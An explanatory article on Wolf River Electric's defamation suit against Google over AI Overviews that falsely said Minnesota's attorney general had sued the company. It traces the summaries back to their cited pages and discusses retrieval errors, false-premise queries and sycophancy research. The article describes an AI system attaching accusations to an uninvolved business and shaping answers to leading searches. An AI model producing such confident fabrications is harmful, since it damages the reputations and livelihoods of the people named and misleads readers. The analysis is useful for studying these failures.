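# Google AI Overviews and the false claim that Minnesota's attorney general sued Wolf River Electric

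## The company, the search feature and the law of defamation

*LTL LED, LLC v. Google LLC* is a defamation lawsuit over text written by an artificial intelligence system. The plaintiff, a Minnesota solar installer that trades as Wolf River Electric, found in 2024 that some Google searches about it returned an AI-written summary, above the ordinary results, with the false statement that the state's attorney general was suing it over deceptive sales practices. Attorney General Keith Ellison had sued other solar businesses in 2022 and 2024, but never Wolf River. The company sued Google in a Minnesota state court in March 2025. Its claims about the summaries and the business it lost because of them remain allegations unless a court finds them to be true.

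Accounts of how the company found out differ slightly. In the complaint attached to its *Summons* (2025), Wolf River Electric dates the discovery to about September 2, 2024. A New York Times report, which appears in The Star as *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025), begins late that year, when sales representatives noticed an unusual number of cancelled contracts. When asked why, the former customers said that a Google search had turned up a settlement with the attorney general. Both accounts could be right if employees saw a summary some months before anyone connected it with the cancellations.

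### Wolf River Electric

Wolf River has its headquarters in Isanti, a small city north of Minneapolis. According to *Wolf River Electric*, a company profile on the solar marketplace EnergySage, the business began in 2014 by refitting buildings with LED lighting (which may explain the "LED" in its legal name) and later moved into electrical contracting and solar. Bensinger writes in *Si la IA difama a alguien, ¿quién es el responsable?*, the Spanish version of the New York Times report, that Justin Nielsen founded the company with three of his best friends and helped make it the largest solar contractor in the state. In a press release about its first ten years, Wolf River Electric said it had over 200 employees.

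Wolf River Electric sells, designs, installs and repairs solar systems for homes and businesses. It provides no loans or financing for them, as it states near the top of its complaint. This matters because one of the attorney general's two real lawsuits was against lenders, and some of the summaries listed Wolf River among them.

### AI Overviews

An AI Overview is the AI-written summary, with links, that Google places above its ordinary search results. Google opened the feature to users in the United States in May 2024, after about a year of public trials under the name Search Generative Experience. It runs on Gemini, Google's family of AI models. Not every search produces an overview. Engadget's *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* cites Google's own figure for the feature's audience, 2 billion people a month.

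Google had been answering questions at the top of its results page for years before AI Overviews, but the older formats work differently. In the ordinary list of links, each entry shows a page's title, its address and a short extract, and the reader has to open the page to learn much more. In a featured snippet, Google quotes a passage from one web page in a box near the top of the results and links to the page. The page's author wrote the words in the box, so if the snippet is false, the page is normally false too.

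Google generates AI Overviews with a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. The model draws on several pages to write an answer in new sentences, and Google places links to some of those pages beside it. According to Engadget, a Munich court that considered the feature in 2026 found that an overview rewrites information "in its own words and according to its own structure". A sentence in an overview can therefore be false even when every page linked beside it is accurate, an error that a quoted snippet cannot easily contain.

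The text of an overview can also change, so two people who search for the same company in different weeks, or with slightly different words, may read different things about it. A Google spokesperson, responding to a Canadian musician's complaint about a false overview, called the summaries "dynamic and frequently changing", according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation*. Google warns on its help pages that AI responses may include mistakes.

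### The attorney general's two solar lawsuits

On April 25, 2022, Ellison sued a group of solar sellers from Utah in Hennepin County District Court, the state trial court for Minneapolis. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office announced the case the next day in *Attorney General Ellison sues solar-panel sales companies, lenders for defrauding Minnesota homeowners* (2022), which lists ten defendants. Four were sales companies: Brio Energy, Bello Solar Energy, Avolta Power and Sunny Solar Utah. Brio had renamed itself Bello and then Avolta as its sales practices came under scrutiny around the country. The other defendants were three company executives and three lenders that had financed the sales, GoodLeap, Sunlight Financial and Corning Credit Union Services Company. The office's *Complaint* lists the same defendants.

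The state alleged that these companies' salespeople claimed to work for, or in partnership with, local utilities, and that the companies used the logo of Xcel Energy, a utility that serves much of the state, in their advertisements. It also alleged that they promised homeowners they would never receive another electricity bill, described tax credits as automatic when some buyers did not qualify, and got signatures on binding contracts and loan agreements by calling them "paperwork" needed to get more information or a credit check. According to the state, executives trained the sales staff in high-pressure tactics, and customers who tried to cancel were threatened with lawsuits and termination fees of thousands of dollars. For those who went ahead, the panels often were not connected to the grid, or did not always work. A system cost from $20,000 to more than $55,000.

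That case ended in settlements. In May 2023 the Minnesota Attorney General's Office reported that it had settled with the last of the ten defendants (*Attorney General Ellison secures final judgments against solar-sales companies that defrauded consumers*, 2023). The settlements banned Avolta, four related companies and their managers from further sales in Minnesota, and secured more than $310,000 in restitution for customers.

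On March 8, 2024, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office announced Ellison's second suit, which was about loans, against GoodLeap, Sunlight Financial, Solar Mosaic and Dividend Solar Finance (*Attorney General Ellison sues solar lenders over $35M in deceptive hidden fees*, 2024). GoodLeap and Sunlight had also been defendants in the 2022 case.

In the practice that Ellison attacked, a lender signs up solar installers as partners, and the installers offer their customers the lender's loan at a strikingly low interest rate. The lender then adds a large upfront fee to the price of the system. The fee goes into the loan principal, so the customer pays interest on it too. According to the state, the fee appears in neither the sales proposal nor the lender's loan disclosures, and the lenders do not let installers identify it when they explain the payment options. In most cases the fee raised the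 customer's cost by 15% to 30%. The state put the total at $35 million since 2017 on roughly 5,000 systems, or about $7,000 a system.

The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Minnesota homeowners say they were hit with huge hidden fees* (2024) describes a St. Paul man who borrowed $46,500 at 3.49% for 17 panels and says he learned only after installation that financing had added roughly $13,000 to the price. The lenders reject the state's claims and say their disclosures follow the law. GoodLeap's spokesman said the fee was the installer's responsibility and allowed the installer to offer a lower rate.

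Minnesota's attorney general sued the solar lending companies under the state's laws on consumer fraud, deceptive trade practices and false advertising, and under its Regulated Loan Act, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Minnesota AG Sues Solar Lending Companies Over Hidden Fees* (2024). The case was in federal court until the U.S. District Court, District of Minnesota, returned it to Hennepin County in January 2025 (*State of Minnesota v. GoodLeap LLC*, 2025).

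Wolf River was not a defendant in either case, and the attorney general's announcements of them do not name it. The Minnesota Star Tribune reported that, in connection with the 2024 case, a Rochester homeowner signed an affidavit for the attorney general about his experience with Wolf River, which had pitched him a $72,500 rooftop system with a loan from Dividend. Wolf River declined to comment on his case. Installers can sell systems with another company's loan, so a witness in a case against lenders can describe an installer that nobody has sued. Ellison's complaint also discusses another installer, All Energy Solar, which was not one of the four companies he sued. He said his investigation had confirmed that many solar businesses "play by the rules".

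### What a defamation plaintiff must prove

Defamation means communicating to others a false statement of fact that harms someone's reputation, with the degree of fault the law requires. State law mostly governs it, within limits that the US Supreme Court has derived from the First Amendment. Both people and companies can sue for it.

Minnesota courts first look for a false statement of fact. Whether the attorney general has sued a company is a fact anyone can check in court records, while a remark that its salespeople are pushy is closer to opinion, for which the law generally gives no remedy. Wolf River Electric alleges that the attorney general has never sued it and that Google presented such a lawsuit as fact.

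The defendant must also have communicated the statement to someone other than the plaintiff. Lawyers call this publication, and one reader can be enough. Here the readers would be the customers and others who ran the searches. A summary seen only by Wolf River's own managers would probably not count as published.

Those readers must reasonably understand the statement to be about the plaintiff. The parties often dispute this when a writer has hinted at someone or described a group. The summaries in the complaint use Wolf River's name.

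The statement must tend to harm the plaintiff's reputation and lower the plaintiff in the eyes of the community. A report that the state is suing a contractor for tricking homeowners into contracts is a fairly clear example. Because it concerns how a company does business, it may also count as defamation per se, which lets courts presume harm without proof of a particular loss. Wolf River Electric pleads defamation per se as a separate count and also claims actual losses from customers who refused to deal with it.

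The last element is fault, and how much of it a plaintiff must prove depends on who the plaintiff is. Public officials and public figures must prove actual malice, a standard that the Supreme Court set in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). Actual malice means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and it has nothing to do with spite. Other plaintiffs, known as private figures, generally need to prove only negligence, a failure to take reasonable care over the truth of the statement. For Google, negligence would depend on whether it took reasonable care to keep its system from producing a false report of this kind, while actual malice would depend on what it knew, or chose to ignore, about the report being false.

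*Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, says that Wolf River "appears not to be a public figure". But in *Jadwin v. Minneapolis Star and Tribune* (1985), Minnesota's supreme court required corporate plaintiffs to prove actual malice against media defendants when the statement concerns a matter of legitimate public interest in the area where it appeared. That rule could apply to Wolf River only if a court decided that Google is a media defendant and that a solar installer's sales practices are such a matter.

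The degree of fault also affects the damages a plaintiff can recover. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) and later cases, a private plaintiff that proves only negligence can recover for harm it can show, but on a matter of public concern it must prove actual malice to collect presumed or punitive damages. That may be one reason why Wolf River Electric accuses Google of much more than negligence, alleging that it published the statements "knowingly, intentionally, and maliciously".

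Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects online services from liability as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Under the law, anyone who creates or develops information, in whole or in part, is an "information content provider". Section 230 normally protects a search engine that links to or quotes another person's false page, but whether it covers sentences written by the search engine's own AI is disputed.

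## What the summaries said and what their sources said

In its complaint, Wolf River Electric quotes six AI Overviews at length. All six came from searches that combined the company's name with words about a lawsuit or the attorney general, and all six included the false claim that the attorney general had sued the company. They differ on most other details, including the date of the supposed suit and Wolf River's business, which some describe as selling solar panels and others as lending money.

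In its answer to the complaint, Google neither confirmed nor disputed the wording. It said the publications "speak for themselves" and denied Wolf River's account wherever that account differs from them.

### The summaries, search by search

The simplest search, "wolf river electric lawsuit", produced at least two different overviews. The first opened with "According to recent news reports" and included the claim that Wolf River "is currently facing a lawsuit from the Minnesota Attorney General" accusing it of misleading customers about savings, high-pressure selling, and "tricking homeowners into signing binding contracts with hidden fees". Key points followed under headings for deceptive marketing, high-pressure tactics, hidden fees and installation issues. The deceptive marketing section included a claim that salespeople had told customers they would stop getting electricity bills, and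 the installation section included a claim that panels malfunctioned or had bad connections to the grid.

In the second version, the suit dated from 2022 and Wolf River was one of several defendants. This version also mentioned roof damage during installation, a free cruise offered as part of a solar deal, sales tactics that some homeowners had called "predatory", and a history of complaints at the Better Business Bureau (BBB), a nonprofit that publishes reviews and complaints about businesses. One favorable detail was an average rating of 4.0 out of 5 from employees.

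A search for "wolf river electric lawsuit minnesota settlement" produced a summary that counted Wolf River among the solar lenders the state had sued because of hidden fees. It also credited the attorney general's office with consent judgments (settlements that a court enters as its own orders) returning over $300,000 to consumers. Ellison did sue solar lenders over hidden fees, but Wolf River was not among them. He recovered about that much money in his earlier case against the Utah sellers. The summary did not state outright that Wolf River had paid any of the money, but the company argues that readers would infer it, and pleads defamation by implication as a separate count.

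For "wolf river electric lawsuit update today", the overview dated the suit to April 2022 and described it as "still ongoing", with details on the attorney general's website. That was wrong even about the real defendants, the last of whom had settled in May 2023. For "wolf river electric company legit lawsuit", the overview again referred to "recent news reports" of a suit, this time with tax credits among the charges. It added that concerns about the legitimacy of the company's practices "are currently being investigated by legal authorities". The remaining summary, from a search for "sued by attorney general", dated the suit to March 2024.

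The complaint lists the sources for only two of the five summaries described in detail here, the first and "update today". The exhibits include printouts of the search pages, each with short extracts from web pages near the top. On the "update today" printout, these extracts match the three sources the complaint lists, so the extracts on the other printouts probably also come from the pages those summaries cite.

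The summaries repeatedly cite four pages: The Minnesota Star Tribune's article about hidden fees on solar loans, the press release in which the Minnesota Attorney General's Office announced the 2022 case, an article about that case published the same day by the radio station KROC, and a customer's review on Angie's List, a directory of home contractors. The first summary also cites a review from the BBB's website.

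| Search, after the company's name | Claim in the summary | Date of the supposed suit | Pages cited | What those pages contain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "lawsuit" (first version) | The state is suing Wolf River over deceptive sales and hidden fees | Current, with no filing date | Newspaper article, 2022 release, KROC article, Angie's List review, BBB review | State suits against other companies; one homeowner's account of a Wolf River sales pitch; two reviews of Wolf River |
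| "lawsuit" (second version) | The state sued Wolf River with other solar companies | 2022 | From the printout: newspaper article, 2022 release, KROC article, Angie's List review | The same suits and account; a review about roof damage |
| "lawsuit Minnesota settlement" | The state sued lenders, including Wolf River; consent judgments returned over $300,000 | None given | From the printout: newspaper article, pages dated July 17 and October 21, 2024 | Consent judgments against solar installers in cases from 2022 and 2023; refunds to consumers |
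| "lawsuit update today" | The state sued Wolf River and others, and the case continues | April 2022 | Newspaper article, 2022 release, KROC article | State suits against other companies; the homeowner's account |
| "company legit lawsuit" | The state has sued Wolf River, and authorities are investigating it | "Recent", with no filing date | From the printout: 2022 release, the review about roof damage, an account of a salesman's remarks about snow on panels | The state's charge that other sellers misled buyers about tax credits; customers' complaints |

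These overviews cannot all describe the same lawsuit. In the settlement version, Wolf River is a lender and the state has already won money, while in the "update today" version, it is a seller in an unresolved case. The two overviews for the plain "lawsuit" search also differ, although the search words were identical. A customer who ran several of these searches might have noticed that something was wrong, but a single search would not have revealed the contradictions.

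### What the cited pages contain

Most of the accusations in the summaries closely match the 2022 release from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office. Those in the first summary about the end of electricity bills, bad grid connections and binding contracts all resemble accusations in the release, sometimes in nearly the same words. But the office made these accusations against the ten defendants in the case, and Wolf River does not appear in the release.

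The accusation about hidden fees comes from the 2024 suit against lenders, which the newspaper article covers, and is not among the charges in the 2022 release. The first summary's phrase "binding contracts with hidden fees" therefore combined accusations from the two cases and applied them to a company that Ellison had not sued in either one.

According to the complaint, KROC's article never mentions Wolf River either. Its headline is "Minnesota AG Suing Four Solar Panel Sales Companies", and the passage quoted in the complaint names the four sales companies and the three lenders from the 2022 case. A reader who clicked through could have seen within a paragraph or two that Wolf River was not among them.

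The Minnesota Star Tribune article does name Wolf River. Near the end, it tells the story of the Rochester homeowner who gave the attorney general an affidavit. Wolf River's $72,500 offer came with extras such as a free cruise. He wanted to pay cash and asked two other companies for bids, which came in at roughly $40,000. When he asked Wolf River about the difference, a salesman disclosed the financing fee. "It just felt incredibly predatory," he told the newspaper.

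This is almost certainly the source of the cruise and the word "predatory" in the second summary. The summary turned one man into "some homeowners", but its account had some basis in fact. The article reports a suit against four lenders, one of which would have financed the system the man was offered, but no suit by the state against Wolf River.

In its original complaint, Wolf River Electric denied that this article contained "anything about customers who claimed they were not properly informed" of the total cost. That was wrong, because the article opens with a St. Paul man who makes that claim about a system from another installer. In the amended complaint, the company added the words "by Wolf River" to the sentence. The narrower denial is easier to defend, since the Rochester man learned of the fee by asking about it and the article does not report that he bought the system.

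The Angie's List review is also about Wolf River. An extract on the printouts begins "Buyer Beware" and accuses the company's installers of damaging a newly installed roof in late October 2022. The complaint does not deny that a customer complained about a roof, but it denies that the review mentions an attorney general's lawsuit, hidden fees, tricked homeowners or misleading talk about savings. It also fairly points out that a customer review is not a news report.

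The complaint describes the BBB page as a review "of Wolf River", posted on January 5, 2024. The first summary cites the page as a source for its claims about high-pressure tactics and installation problems. The company's only denial about this page is that the review mentions action by the attorney general.

Some press coverage has claimed more than the company did. *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*, from the online advertising trade publication PPC Land, lists the cited pages and states that none of them mentioned Wolf River. This is wrong, because the newspaper article does mention the company. The amended complaint, as quoted in Reason's post about the case, *Large Libel Models*, states that "none of the referenced materials in fact contained the information Google claimed they did". That is accurate about the supposed lawsuit but too broad for the summaries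 as a whole, because the cited pages did include the cruise and the damaged roof.

None of the five cited pages supports the central claim, that the state had sued Wolf River, but some of the smaller claims have partial support. The difference affects what the company has to prove. Wolf River also lists as false the statement that many of its customers had significant problems with installation. Google could point to a couple of reviews that describe such problems, though a couple of reviews are not "many customers". Wolf River's ratings on the March 12 printout were mixed: 4.0 from 41 reviews at the BBB, 2.9 from 15 on Angie's List and 2.2 from 10 on Yelp. An accurate overview could have mentioned some unhappy customers without saying that the attorney general had sued the company.

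One page in the ordinary results below the summaries did contain the false claim. In a Reddit discussion titled "Possible Devil Corp", a user wrote on February 27, 2025 that the Minnesota attorney general was suing Wolf River over contracts with large hidden fees. None of the source lists in the complaint includes the discussion, and the comment appeared almost six months after the company says it first saw the claim on Google. The company says the user was repeating what Google had published. The timing makes that possible, but the part of the comment quoted in the complaint gives no source.

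The summary on the settlement printout linked Wolf River to the attorney general's settlements. Further down the same page, the ordinary results included the attorney general's May 2023 announcement that the last of the ten defendants had settled. Beneath that entry Google printed "Missing: wolf river", its usual note that a page lacks some of the words in the search.

### Advice to complain to the attorney general

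Some summaries included advice. The settlement version said that consumers who had problems with solar advertisers, installers or lenders could file a complaint with the attorney general's office, and it gave two of the office's telephone numbers. The numbers are real, and the advice was sound for customers of the companies Ellison had actually sued, but it came directly after the false claim that Wolf River was one of them.

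The "company legit lawsuit" version was more pointed, advising anyone who felt misled "by Wolf River Electric" to consider filing a complaint with the attorney general's office. It also had the headings "Do your research" and "Ask questions", with text under the first about what to do before signing a contract with Wolf River. In the 2022 release, Ellison had encouraged Minnesotans interested in solar power to "do their research and ask lots of questions", but the summary turned this general advice about the industry into a warning about Wolf River.

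PPC Land reports that several of the summaries included advice to file complaints against Wolf River. Of the six texts in the legal complaint, only this one connects that advice to the company by name.

Wolf River Electric alleges that Google directed several customers to complain to the attorney general, and that they did. Google answered that it did not know whether customers had complained, and denied directing them to. Wolf River's legal complaint gives no names or dates for these customers. A customer's complaint to the attorney general's office does not by itself show that an AI Overview prompted it. The Rochester homeowner, for example, had already given the office his affidavit by November 2024, and his grievance was about a sales pitch he had heard himself.

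The first words in the summary that might have made a reader cautious were in a notice at the bottom: "Generative AI is experimental. For legal advice, consult a professional." The company says that a reader had to click "Show more" to see it. The notice is advice about where to get legal help, and gives no particular reason to doubt that a lawsuit exists.

### The searches that Google suggested

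According to the complaint, when someone typed Wolf River Electric's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding "lawsuit". Longer suggestions followed "lawsuit" with "reddit", "update Minnesota", "update today" or "Minnesota settlement".

The complaint also includes the phrases "Wolf River Electric company legit lawsuit" and "Wolf River Electric sued by Attorney General". The amended complaint includes two more, ending in "lawsuit 2022" and "lawsuit 2023".

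It is harder to tell how many customers saw these suggestions. One exhibit lists them with "logo" and "locations", so it seems to show what appeared after someone typed the company's name and then the letter "l". Someone who typed only the name may have seen different suggestions.

The complaint also quotes Google's help page on autocomplete, according to which predictions "reflect real searches that have been done on Google". The quoted passage lists the language of the search, the user's location and trending interest as other factors Google considers. The copy of the page in the exhibits also lists "Your past searches", which the complaint leaves out. Employees who had been looking up the supposed lawsuit for months might have seen more suggestions about it than a new customer would.

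Their own searches probably do not explain everything, though. At the bottom of the March 12 printout, Google listed related searches that included "lawsuit update", "lawsuit reddit", "lawsuit Minnesota settlement" and "Wolf River Electric pyramid scheme", and the page carries the note "Results are not personalized". The same printout also lists an innocent match for "lawsuit", a case that Wolf River itself had filed in conciliation court, Minnesota's small-claims court.

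A suggested search is a phrase, not a statement that someone was sued. Wolf River Electric argues that the suggestions led people to the summaries, and that the summaries gave them the false statement.

### When the company captured the summaries

According to the complaint, employees discovered the false claim around September 2, 2024. The first summary is probably not the text they found, because it cites the newspaper article, which came out on November 8, 2024, more than two months later. But the complaint's next paragraph introduces that summary with "Specifically, Google's publication states", as though it were the text they had found.

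The exhibits point to a much later date. The printed page for the first summary seems to be from March 5, 2025, and the company printed the settlement and "company legit lawsuit" pages that same evening. The "update today" page is from the morning of March 6. The page for the second version of the plain "lawsuit" search is from March 12, the day on which the company's lawyer signed the complaint. (The complaint calls this page Exhibit 5, but it sits in the court file as Exhibit 4, with the help page on autocomplete in its place.)

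For the settlement and "company legit lawsuit" searches, the web address in the complaint also differs from the one on the printout. The company apparently ran each of these searches more than once, so the text it quotes may not come from the printed page, and the sources on the printout may not be exactly the ones shown with that text.

The dated search pages attached to the original complaint are all from March 2025, so they are better evidence of what customers read that month than of what anyone read the previous autumn. PPC Land overlooks this when it presents the quoted text as what executives found on September 2, 2024. The company may still have found a false overview that September, because both of Ellison's real lawsuits were public by March 2024 and an overview could have made the same mistake using older pages.

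The date also matters because, from November 8, a customer who searched for Wolf River could have found a newspaper article that gave an unflattering account of its sales practices and reported that the attorney general was suing solar lenders. If a customer canceled late in 2024, it would help to know whether they had read an AI Overview, the article, or both.

The amended complaint keeps the first summary's September date and wording. It mainly adds four plaintiffs, all officers of the company: general manager Justin Nielsen, chief executive Vladimir Marchenko, president Luka Bozek and chief financial officer Jonathan Latcham. According to Reason, some AI Overviews named all four, if the exhibits are correct. This matters to their claims because a false statement about a company does not automatically defame the people who run it.

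The amended complaint also accuses Google more directly of knowing that its sources did not support the summaries. Wolf River argues, for example, that Google published the claims "knowing that the KROC Article never mentions Wolf River". The mismatch between the article and the summary is good evidence that the summary was wrong, but it does not show what anyone at Google knew.

PPC Land reports that on November 11, 2025, eight months after Wolf River Electric sued Google, a search for "wolf river electric complaint" still returned the false claim that the attorney general was suing the company over its sales practices. The search did not include the word "lawsuit".

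## How a search for a lawsuit can produce a false one

Google does not appear to have published a technical explanation of the false summaries about Wolf River. Its public comment, according to PPC Land, was that "with any new technology, mistakes can happen". Wolf River Electric says in its complaint that Google "fabricated" the lawsuit, but does not explain how the software would have done so. Any explanation is therefore an inference from the summaries, the pages they cited and Google's general descriptions of the feature.

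Most likely, someone searched for the company's name with the word "lawsuit", Google's software found some pages about solar lawsuits and others about Wolf River, and a language model combined them into one story. The summaries are strong evidence that accusations against other companies were attributed to Wolf River, but weaker evidence about which step went wrong.

### From the search to the summary

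AI Overviews use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches documents and a language model then writes an answer from them. Google outlines its version in a guide for website owners, *AI features and your website* (2025), and describes a similar system in more detail in a patent, *Generative summaries for search results* (2023). A patent covers what a company might build, so the live product may differ.

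Before fetching anything, Google's software may expand the search by running several related searches on subtopics of the original one, which the guide calls "query fan-out". In the patent, the extra results can come from related searches, the user's recent searches, or searches that the software infers. For "wolf river electric sued by attorney general", a natural extra search would be something like "Minnesota attorney general solar lawsuit". That search would find Ellison's real cases, but it would omit the company's name, the one detail that separates a relevant lawsuit from an irrelevant one. Google has not disclosed which extra searches, if any, it ran here.

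The evidence about the next step, retrieval, is better because the company's printouts show some of what Google found. One of the attorney general's announcements appeared in the results even though Google noted that "wolf river" was missing from it, so a page does not need to contain every word of a search to appear. The overviews drew on similarly loose matches, since two of the pages they cited most often never mention Wolf River.

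The printouts also include two different extracts from that newspaper article. One, among the links that seem to belong to the overview, is a sentence about a homeowner who contacted Wolf River after hearing its radio advertisements. The other, in the ordinary results on the same page, is about Ellison suing four lenders. These passages are far apart in the article, and the text between them makes clear that the lenders are the defendants. If the language model received both passages without that text, it could easily have connected the company to the lawsuit. We don't know whether it received them that way.

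Retrieval could not have turned up a correction either, because before this dispute nobody had a reason to publish a page saying that the attorney general had not sued Wolf River. A person could have searched the court records, found no case, and concluded that there was no lawsuit. Software that writes from a handful of web pages has no comparable check unless its designers have it treat missing evidence as a reason not to answer.

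The language model then writes the summary as new text, based on the search and the retrieved passages. To be accurate, it must match each accusation to the company it was made against. KROC News' *Minnesota AG Suing Four Solar Panel Sales Companies*, one of the cited pages, quotes the state's charge that the Utah sellers had "tricked homeowners" into "signing binding contracts". The first summary repeats the charge in nearly the same words, but against Wolf River.

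Several things made this an easy mistake. Wolf River and the real defendants worked in the same industry and state. KROC's list of the four sellers includes alternative names for some of them, such as Pure Solar Energy and Total Solar Solutions, so a model writing about "solar companies" had many similar names to process. The attorney general's 2024 announcement also describes solar installers as the lenders' business partners, and Wolf River had offered at least one customer a loan from a lender in that case.

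Finally, Google adds the links. According to its guide, its models identify supporting web pages while they generate a response. The patent describes one way to do this: software converts a sentence and a web page into lists of numbers that represent their content, and links the two if the numbers are close enough. This comparison is good at finding pages on the same subject but much less reliable for checking one name in a sentence. "Ellison sued several solar lenders, including Wolf River Electric" would probably closely match a press release about Ellison suing several solar lenders, even if the release didn't mention Wolf River Electric. If Google uses something like the patented method, a link beside a sentence may mean only that the page is about the same topic.

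In *AI Overviews: About last week* (2024), a post about a run of absurd answers soon after the US launch, Google's head of search, Liz Reid, wrote that overviews generally do not "hallucinate" in the way that other language model products might, because they show only information backed by top web results. She attributed most errors to misinterpreted searches, misread language on web pages, or a lack of good information on a topic. All of these could have contributed to the Wolf River error. But no cited page contains the claim that the state sued Wolf River, so the claim is a fabrication in the ordinary sense, even if the rest of the summary came from real pages.

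### When facts move from one name to another

In *Sufficient Context* (2025), Joren, Zhang and colleagues, a team that included several Google researchers, tested what happens when a language model receives documents that are relevant to a question but do not answer it. They sorted questions by whether the retrieved text contained enough information to answer them, then compared how often the models answered correctly, answered wrongly or declined to answer.

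Gemma, a small model that Google makes freely available, gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions when it had no retrieved text. When it had text that was insufficient to answer the question, it gave wrong answers to 66.1%. The text seems to have made the model more likely to answer without giving it the information it needed to answer correctly. Larger models, including Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, also often gave a wrong answer when they should have declined to answer. The Wolf River searches were similar, in that the pages contained plenty about solar lawsuits but nothing to show whether the state had sued this company.

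*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can keep similar subjects apart. Models received sets of documents about different people or things with the same name, mixed with irrelevant documents and documents containing planted errors. They had to give the right answer for each subject and leave out false answers. Llama 3.3 70B, a large open model from Meta, answered about a third of the questions fully correctly.

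That test was harder than the Wolf River searches in one respect, because nobody could confuse the names "Wolf River Electric" and "GoodLeap". The models in both studies are also older than the ones Google uses now, and the overviews run on a version of Gemini that Google has adapted for search. So these error rates do not apply to AI Overviews, but the experiments show that adding real documents can make a confident wrong answer more likely.

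Two other disputes over AI Overviews may involve the same kind of error. Search Engine Journal reports that Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler, says an overview described him as a convicted sex offender on the national registry. He learned of it in December 2025, after a First Nation confronted him with the summary and canceled his concert. Canadian press reports attributed the error to confusion with another man with the same surname. Google said only that the feature sometimes misinterprets web content.

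ASIS International (2026) reports that an overview in Germany falsely linked two Munich publishing companies to fraudulent schemes. As with Wolf River, the overview accused a business, and the other companies in the story may well have been real. The two cases make it less likely that the Wolf River error came from something peculiar to that company, though neither establishes what went wrong in Minnesota.

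### One summary compared with its source

The summary for "wolf river electric sued by attorney general" is the easiest to check in detail. In the complaint, Wolf River Electric identifies the page Google credited as its source, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office announcement of March 8, 2024, about Ellison's suit against solar lenders. The table compares each claim in the summary with that announcement.

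| Claim in the summary | What the announcement contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ellison sued several solar lending companies in March 2024 | A suit against four solar lenders | Match |
| Wolf River Electric was one of them | GoodLeap, Sunlight Financial, Solar Mosaic and Dividend Solar Finance; no mention of Wolf River | False |
| The companies broke state laws on deceptive trade practices and lending | The same charges, and a charge of illegally high interest | Match |
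| They charged hidden fees on solar panel purchases | Hidden fees on more than 5,000 purchases | Match |
| They inflated the cost of solar systems | Fees that inflated the cost of those systems | Match |
| They prevented customers from comparing prices | Practices that "prevented comparison shopping" | Match |
| They deceived customers about the financial benefits of solar panels | No such charge | From another page |
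| They promised automatic tax credits and rebates that some customers could not get | No such charge; tax credits appear only because the fees often canceled out their benefit | From another page |
| Ellison recommends doing research and asking questions | The same advice, with more detail | Match |
| He encourages consumers to report concerns with solar companies or lenders | A nearly identical sentence | Match |
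| Three telephone numbers for complaints | The same three numbers | Match |

Eight of the eleven claims match the announcement, some of them closely enough that the model must have had its text or a near copy. Two probably came from somewhere else. The charge about financial benefits resembles the 2022 case, in which the Minnesota Attorney General's Office accused the Utah sellers of misrepresenting the "financial benefits of purchasing solar panels" and of describing tax credits as automatic.

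Both could also have come from other sources. The Minnesota Star Tribune reported that federal regulators and watchdog groups had criticized parts of the industry for misleading people about tax credits and the benefits of solar. In July 2024 the attorney general also settled with four companies over their solar advertising and barred them from making further misrepresentations in it (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison takes actions to protect consumers from deceptive conduct*, 2024). So the model probably drew on more than one page, even though the complaint identifies only one.

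The inclusion of Wolf River's name is the only claim in the table that no known source supports for anyone. Each later accusation is against "the companies", so naming Wolf River as one of them turns each into an accusation against Wolf River. The complaint lists twelve false statements from this summary alone, and all twelve depend on the name.

The simplest explanation is that the name came from the search. The model had a question about Wolf River being sued and a document about the attorney general suing solar lenders, and it wrote an answer that fitted both. The newspaper article is another possible source, since it connects Wolf River with Dividend, one of the lenders in the case. But the article describes Wolf River as the company selling the system, while the summary calls it a lender. The article also came out too late to explain the false claim that the company says it found in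 September 2024.

Very few changes would have made the summary accurate. It could have reported that Ellison sued four lenders in March 2024 and that his announcement did not mention Wolf River Electric. Customers would have learned something useful about solar loans, and Wolf River would have had little reason to complain.

### The word "lawsuit"

The searches in the complaint are leading queries, meaning that their wording implies a lawsuit exists. A person who types "wolf river electric lawsuit" may only want to know whether there is one, but someone looking for news of a real case would type the same words. Some of the other searches imply more. "Lawsuit update today" suggests an ongoing case, and "lawsuit Minnesota settlement" suggests one that ended in a payment.

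The summaries followed these suggestions. The summary for the "update today" search described a case that was "still ongoing", and the one for the "settlement" search described consent judgments and money for consumers. Google retrieved overlapping but not identical results for the two searches, which could partly explain the difference. Still, the details of the supposed lawsuit changed to fit the user's search terms, which would not happen with a real lawsuit.

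False premises were a problem for Google's search results before AI Overviews. In August 2022 Google announced that it had trained its systems to recognize searches for which a featured snippet would be inappropriate, such as one asking when Snoopy assassinated Abraham Lincoln. It said this had reduced the number of snippets in such cases by 40%. The premise about Snoopy is obviously false, but the premise of a search for "wolf river electric lawsuit" is plausible, because many companies have been sued, so Google's software would have had to check it.

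Language models often accept a false premise when they answer a question. *Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 585 physician-checked questions that a cancer patient might ask, each containing a mistaken assumption. In the first version of the study, none of the leading models tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, corrected the assumption more than 30% of the time. The researchers selected questions that were difficult for models, so the failure rate on ordinary questions would be lower. Newer models may also do better.

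A related problem is sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to go along with what a user says or seems to want, even when the user is wrong. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured it in *When helpfulness backfires*, using 50 drugs with both a brand name and a generic name. They told each model that one version had new side effects and asked it to write a message advising people to take the other. The request makes no sense because both names refer to the same drug, and the researchers had confirmed that the models could match them. OpenAI's GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini still wrote the message every time. Refusals rose sharply when the researchers told the models that they could refuse and asked them to recall the relevant facts first.

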